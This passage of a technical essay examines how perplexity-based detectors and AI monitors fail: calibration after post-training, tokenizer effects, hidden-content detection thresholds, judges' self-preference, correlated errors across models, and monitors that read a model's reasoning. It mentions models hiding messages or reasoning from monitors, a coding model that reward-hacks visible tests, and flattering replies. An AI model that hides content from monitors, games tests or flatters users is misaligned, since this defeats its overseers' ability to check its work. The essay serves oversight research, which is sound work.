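| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but made the models worse at estimating their chance of being right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that on a harder version of the test, Gemma 3 27B's calibration error rose from 4 to 48 points, while its accuracy fell slightly.

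These tests cover one token per question, whereas a safety tool adds up surprisal over a whole text. Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that instruction tuning raised log loss on human text and lowered the entropy of the models' own output. In some large models, the entropy fell below the log loss.

Suppose people choose equally often between two phrasings. A base model that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a log loss of 1 bit. If post-training moves the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the log loss is 0.07 bits for the favoured phrasing and 4.3 for the other, an average of 2.2. A detector that uses the post-trained model would mark half of these writers as suspicious for a harmless choice of words. Post-training can also change the probabilities of reasoning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that a model's original solutions, right or wrong, became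 less probable during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Researchers disagree about which training stage makes a model's probabilities less accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model and found that calibration was still fairly good after instruction tuning but poor after training on preferred and rejected answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked OLMo 2 to make random choices with stated probabilities. The distance between the model's choices and the stated probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the full training sequence cut diversity scores by 41% to 82% on eight general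 measurements, but reinforcement learning on maths applied directly to the base model left most of them almost unchanged. These results needn't conflict, because accurate confidence in an answer and varied output are different properties, but they mean a developer can't infer the size of the error from the name of the training method.

A base model is therefore the safer default for scoring human text. Using the chat model to screen its own prompts saves computation, but the scores are subject to these distortions. The distortions can help in recognising a chat model's writing, however, and Binoculars uses a chat model as its scoring model for this purpose.

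### A wrong prediction that the average hides

Even an accurate and confident model must be wrong about some texts it gives a low perplexity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a simple task in which a model has to repeat a string of 0s and 1s.

The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models, with compact position embeddings. This means that the numbers marking each token's position stay within a bounded range, as they do in most current models. The model always outputs the likelier bit, and no probability falls below some fixed minimum. Finally, there must be an infinite string, $\alpha$, whose every beginning the model copies correctly, giving each bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below 1/2. Then for any $\epsilon>0$ and every large enough length $N$,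 there is a string $\beta$ that the model copies wrongly even though its average surprisal is below

$$-\log_2(1-\gamma)+\epsilon.$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the first $N$ bits of $\alpha$ and flip one of them to get $\beta$.
2. By an earlier continuity theorem, changing a small enough fraction of such a model's input, while keeping the last token, barely changes its output probabilities. In a long string, one bit is a small enough fraction.
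3. Given $\beta$, the model therefore still outputs $\alpha$ and gets the flipped bit wrong.
4. The other bits have nearly the same surprisal as before. The flipped bit has a higher one, but the minimum probability limits it, and dividing by $N$ makes its effect on the average vanish.

If the model gives each bit of $\alpha$ a probability of 99%, each correct bit adds 0.0145 bits to the total and the flipped one adds about 6.6. For a string of 1,000 bits, the error raises the average from 0.0145 to 0.0211 and the perplexity from 1.010 to 1.015. For 100,000 bits, the average rises by less than 0.0001. The bound approaches zero only if the probability given to each bit of $\alpha$ approaches 100%. If that probability is 60%, the bound stays near 0.74 bits.

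Veličković and colleagues compute surprisal with the model's own output as context, while a detector uses the actual text. The argument still holds because the detector's context differs from $\alpha$ in only one more place, which adds at most one more high-surprisal token, just after the flipped bit.

They tested the prediction on a small Transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the two perplexities converged and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. More training may not help much, since the correction from one wrong bit also shrinks in inverse proportion to the string's length.

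The theorem shows only that such strings exist, not that they are common or harmful. Still, a detector can't rely on a low average over a long text to show that the model predicted the decisive tokens. Changing one digit of an account number, or deleting "not" from an instruction, adds a few bits to a total of thousands. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) likewise finds that perplexity overlooks the key tokens in long texts. A detector could look for the most surprising token instead, but a 6.6-bit token would stand out only in a copied string, not in ordinary prose, which averages 3.7 bits per token.

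Veličković and colleagues also criticise perplexity as a way to choose between models. Suppose one model assigns its answers to yes-or-no questions a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time, for a log loss of 0.72 bits. Another assigns its answers a probability of 99.9% and is right 90% of the time. Its log loss is 1.00 bits, because each mistake has a loss of about 10 bits, so choosing by perplexity selects the less accurate model. That choice suits a tool that measures code length, since the overconfident model would produce longer files, but not a tool that needs correct answers.

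Mismatches between perplexity and accuracy are more common on unfamiliar data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

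### How tokenizers change perplexity

Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer divides a text. Suppose one tokenizer splits a Japanese character into three tokens with surprisals of 6, 2 and 0.5 bits, while another treats it as a single token of 8.5 bits. The total is the same, but the first averages 2.8 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 7, and the second averages 8.5, which gives 362. A filter with a threshold of 100 would flag the character only with the second tokenizer. Chiu (2026) found that GPT-2's tokenizer uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while some newer ones use less than four times as many.

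The effect is smaller in English but can still change a ranking. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy ran 19 models on the same Wikipedia text. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. To compare models, they divided each model's total surprisal by the number of tokens Llama 3 uses. If a model has perplexity $P$ and uses $n$ tokens where Llama 3 uses $m$, its adjusted perplexity is $P^{\,n/m}$. The adjustment raised Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99 and Gemma 3 27B from 4.74 to 4.90, which reversed their order.

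Bits per byte avoid the need for a reference tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 q(x)}{\text{number of bytes in } x}.$$

The number of bytes depends only on the stored text, so splitting the text into smaller tokens doesn't lower the score. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes software that assigns each token's surprisal to the bytes the token covers, so an analyst can see where in a document one model does better than another.

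Bits per byte are safer for comparing models on one text, but not for comparing languages, because the usual encoding, UTF-8, stores an English letter in one byte and most Japanese characters in three. The measure also counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens. A model may give some probability to other splits of the same characters, so the computed surprisal is slightly too high.

### How much text a detector needs

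Suppose that the surprisal of tokens in harmless text has a standard deviation of 3 bits and that hidden content adds 0.3 bits per token on average. For $n$ independent tokens, the average has a standard error of $3/\sqrt n$ bits. A three-sigma signal, one three standard errors above normal, requires

$$0.3=3\cdot\frac{3}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so } n=900.$$

A threshold at three standard errors would miss half of the texts with hidden content, because their average lies on the threshold. To catch 99.9% of them with the same rate of false alarms, their average must be six standard errors from that of texts without hidden content, which requires 3,600 tokens.

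Real tokens aren't independent, since a passage that is hard to predict tends to stay that way. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) estimates a Hurst exponent of 0.70 for surprisal in text, where 0.5 means no dependence. If the standard error shrank as slowly as that implies, the detector would need about 84,000 tokens instead of 900. But the paper also measures directly how the spread of summed surprisal grows with length. That exponent was between 0.44 and 0.52 for seven of eight collections of text, close to the 0.5 of independent tokens, so the estimate of 900 may be roughly right within a document.

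Differences between documents are a bigger problem. Suppose harmless text on a new subject averages 0.5 bits more per token than the familiar text used to set the threshold. The table shows how often a detector would flag each kind of text if the threshold were 0.15 bits per token above the familiar text's average, assuming document averages follow a bell curve.

| Tokens | Familiar harmless text flagged | Familiar text with hidden content flagged | Harmless text on a new subject flagged |
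|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 69% | 88% |
| 900 | 7% | 93% | 99.98% |
| 3,600 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A longer text lets the detector measure average surprisal more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a high average comes from hidden content or an unknown change of subject. If the averages of harmless documents have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, hidden content that shifts the average by 0.3 bits can be detected with an AUC of at most 0.66, even in infinitely long documents.

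### Correcting the scores

An operator can measure the average surprisal of harmless text in each domain and compare new text with the average for its domain. This would help prompt filters that wrongly flag code or mathematics. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) created *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures how well models fit 546 domains, because a single perplexity hides the differences between them. If the surprisal of documents in a domain has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, an operator needs about 100 documents to estimate the domain's average with a standard error of 0.05 bits. The operator has no such sample for a new subject, and an attacker can choose a domain where harmless text varies widely. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Perplexity* that perplexity can be unreliable on long, irrelevant inputs, so each domain may need separate baselines for different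 text lengths.

Subtracting the surprisal under a reference model can cancel much of the effect of a new subject, even an unanticipated one. But if hidden content adds 0.3 bits under the scoring model and 0.25 under the reference model, the subtraction also removes most of the signal. For the method to work, a new subject has to raise surprisal by a similar amount under both models, while hidden content has to raise it much more under the scoring model.

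The scoring model's entropy, which is the expected surprisal under its own probabilities, can also serve as the baseline. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that in human text, actual surprisal rose almost one for one with expected surprisal, with a slope of 0.971. The match was looser for text by weak language models. This baseline fails where the scoring model is confidently wrong, because expected surprisal is then low and actual surprisal is high.

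Developers can reduce overconfidence during fine-tuning with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for answers other than the given one. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this lowered calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with almost no loss of accuracy. That result doesn't guarantee more accurate surprisal scores on emails or code, so the operator still has to check the scores on the traffic the tool will process.

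The operator needs new baselines whenever the scoring model, tokenizer or chat template changes. If an update to the scoring model lowers the surprisal of ordinary text by 0.3 bits and the operator keeps the old baseline, hidden content that adds 0.3 bits will bring a text back to exactly the level the detector treats as normal. Keeping the old scoring model avoids this shift. But if the tool monitors a chat model's replies, an update to the chat model can change their usual surprisal, and the operator then needs to set a new baseline from fresh replies known to be harmless. Replay checks on a model's output also need new baselines when new hardware changes the rounding noise.

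## When the scoring model shares the biases of what it measures

Even a well-calibrated scoring model assigns high probability to errors that are common in its training text. If 60% of the web pages about an event give the same wrong date, a perfectly calibrated model assigns that date a probability of 60%. Another model trained on the same pages will often write that date, and the date's surprisal under the scoring model will be low.

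The measurement is circular, because a text gets a low surprisal when the scoring model would probably have written something similar. Habits that the scoring model shares with the model it measures are therefore as hard to detect as shared errors. Suppose a chat model flatters the user in nine replies out of ten, and an operator scores its replies with the same model. The choice to flatter adds 0.15 bits of surprisal and the choice to be frank adds 3.3, so the frank reply looks more suspicious. Auditors face a similar circularity when they need a sample of innocent reasoning in order to look for hidden messages.

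### A false belief in both models

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses the example of a model that says the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. If a scoring model has learned the correct year and gives "1942" a probability of one in 1,000, the wrong answer has a surprisal of 10 bits and stands out. If the scoring model has learned the same wrong year, it might give "1942" a probability of 90% and "1941" a probability of 1%, so the wrong answer would have a surprisal of 0.15 bits and the correct one 6.6 bits. Subtracting the surprisal from a reference model that had also learned the wrong year wouldn't help, because the two models' values would nearly cancel.

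Gorbett and Jana tested whether a second model's perplexity can identify wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, its AUC averaged 0.73 across 15 pairs of small open models, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. In one pair, perplexity was about nine times higher when only the answering model was wrong than in the other cases. The second model was always at least as accurate as the answering model, which made the task easier.

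The method failed when Qwen2.5 7B scored Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the AUC fell to 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a second model is uninformative when its knowledge has gaps similar to the first model's. Mistral's own entropy still reached an AUC of 0.85.

### Judges and familiar text

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate answers or pick the better of two. The judge's verdicts can depend on how familiar the text is, even though it doesn't output a surprisal. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this in eight chat models from 2023. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request.

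GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. The researchers used the difference, 0.52, as the measure of its self-preference. This may overstate the bias, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs and some votes against it may have been mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer was really better in 95% of pairs and people chose the worse answer 10% of the time. A judge that always chose the better answer would then score 0.67 on this measure despite having no bias.

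To find a cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers under each judge and grouped the pairs by the difference. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they couldn't obtain perplexities from either. Five of the other six judges tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did.

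The researchers concluded that judges prefer their own answers because those answers are familiar. The comparison with people makes this conclusion more convincing because it accounts for the possibility that predictable answers are better. But the evidence is only correlational and doesn't include GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

### What familiarity leaves unexplained

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 newer judges to check answers against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text avoided commas or a program passed a certain test. Software could establish the correct verdict for instruction-following and coding, but for medical conversations the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which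 it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On coding, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The researchers could calculate perplexity only for the nine judges with open weights. They also asked these judges whether they had written each output. The table shows the ratio for the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, then for the judges' own outputs, split by whether the judge recognised the output as its own.

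| Task | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Recognised as its own | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Health questions | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be 1 among equally familiar outputs. On coding, it was clearly higher. The health result is less informative because the nine judges' overall ratios averaged about 1.0, so there was little self-preference to explain. On instructions, the overall average was about 1.1, and the bias disappeared among low-perplexity outputs.

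Recognition separated the coding outputs much better than perplexity did, but the two may not be independent, since a judge could recognise its own writing partly by how predictable it is. A quarter of all outputs is also a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may still have the lowest perplexity within it. A high ratio on coding could also come from a repeated mistake rather than favouritism, because a model that writes a faulty program after misunderstanding the problem may misunderstand it in the same way when judging that program.

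Language is another source of bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding language to the statistical model explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues note that their perplexity measurements were noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is.

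Familiarity therefore explains some of the judges' bias, but adjusting scores for perplexity would leave a substantial part of it. Using a more capable judge may not help either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of nearly equal quality and found that stronger models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equally good, so the measured bias would exclude any preference those two models share with the judges.

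### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the same quantity for independent models with the same average probability on the correct answer. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree 65.3% of the time (64% on the correct option and 1.3% on a wrong one). If the real models agree 75% of the time, CAPA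 is 0.28.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were also more accurate, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked more answers correct for a smaller Qwen model than for Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

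In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers within the same accuracy band, so neither copying within a company nor accuracy alone explains the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper found no public statement of a link between them.

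Newer studies found similar overlap on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead unrelated readers.

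*The One-Word Census* (2026) measures models' shared habits directly in bits. It scores each of 105 models' one-word answers by how surprising they are given the other models' answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest average, 5.30 bits, but 91 of the models averaged 2.09 bits or less. For comparison, a choice among four equally likely words carries 2 bits.

### The closest model reads best

These results favour a scoring model unlike the one that wrote the text. But an unfamiliar model may misread the text, for instance if the writer uses private codewords. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues separate these problems in their analysis of monitors that read a model's reasoning $Z$ after a prompt $X$ and predict a property of its output $O$. Let $\pi$ be the monitored model's probabilities for the output and $q$ the monitor's estimate of them. Let $g$ be the correct verdict on an output, expressed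 as probabilities, and $v$ the monitor's verdict. The monitor's total error $\varepsilon$, measured as the KL divergence of its predictions from the best possible ones, satisfies

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O\mid X,Z))\big]}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(g(Y\mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y\mid X,O))\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}.$$

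The monitor's accuracy is then at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible, with $\varepsilon$ in nats. If the monitor predicts outputs with the monitored model's probabilities, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the information gap is zero. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use this result to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor.

The elicitation error remains. Suppose a coding model has learned to accept programs that pass only the visible tests. It may predict from its reasoning exactly which program it will write and still approve it. An elicitation error of just 0.02 nats allows accuracy to fall 20 points below the best possible.

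The formula allows an operator to use the monitored model to predict what it will do and an unrelated model to judge whether that is acceptable. The replay check on a server's output only needs a scoring model close to the one that is supposed to have written the reply, because the check tests whether that particular model wrote it. A test of whether a reply is true or harmless also needs a scoring model that doesn't share the errors of the model that wrote the reply.

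### Scoring models from other families

Choosing a scoring model from another developer's family is the simplest way to gain some independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the benefit on 15 open models from five families. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

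$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The measured gain from pairing models of different families was even smaller. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, the correlation was 0.26 for these pairs and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An operator should therefore choose a second model mainly for its accuracy on the task. Even then, disagreement between two probes revealed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

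Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

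### Ensembles and corpus counts

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

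$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in 1,000. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority. People disagreed on many of the items, so the results may be worse than they would be on questions with clear answers.

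Ensembles can still reduce a particular judge's bias. In Pombal and colleagues' coding test, a majority vote of five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from about 20 to 4.2. But the judges agreed more often than chance on tests that every model's program had failed, so they shared some errors. Early detectors of machine-written text shared errors too, wrongly flagging the same essays by non-native writers.

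Counts of word sequences in a fixed collection of text don't have the habits that a neural scoring model picks up in post-training. But they do reflect falsehoods common in the collection, and pairs of tokens are too short to represent most facts. Counts of longer sequences could show how often pages give 1942 as an event's date, but not whether that date is right.

### Testing with planted errors

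An operator can measure the blind spot by planting an error whose correct answer is known. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes software that fine-tunes a model on sums with fabricated answers and measures the surprisal of those answers, separately for sums the model has seen and sums it hasn't. An operator could use it to fine-tune the monitored model on such sums, then score that model's answers twice, once with an unchanged scoring model and once with a copy fine-tuned on the same sums. The drop in surprisal from the first scoring to the second would measure how much harder an error is to detect when both models share the false belief behind it.

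Researchers can also test a monitor by planting errors. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues knew the flaw in their mathematics grader, so they could identify the answers that exploited it and check whether the monitor detected them.

A tool that catches known errors in one subject may miss errors in another. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. An operator therefore needs planted errors from every subject the tool will cover, and planted errors can test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of.
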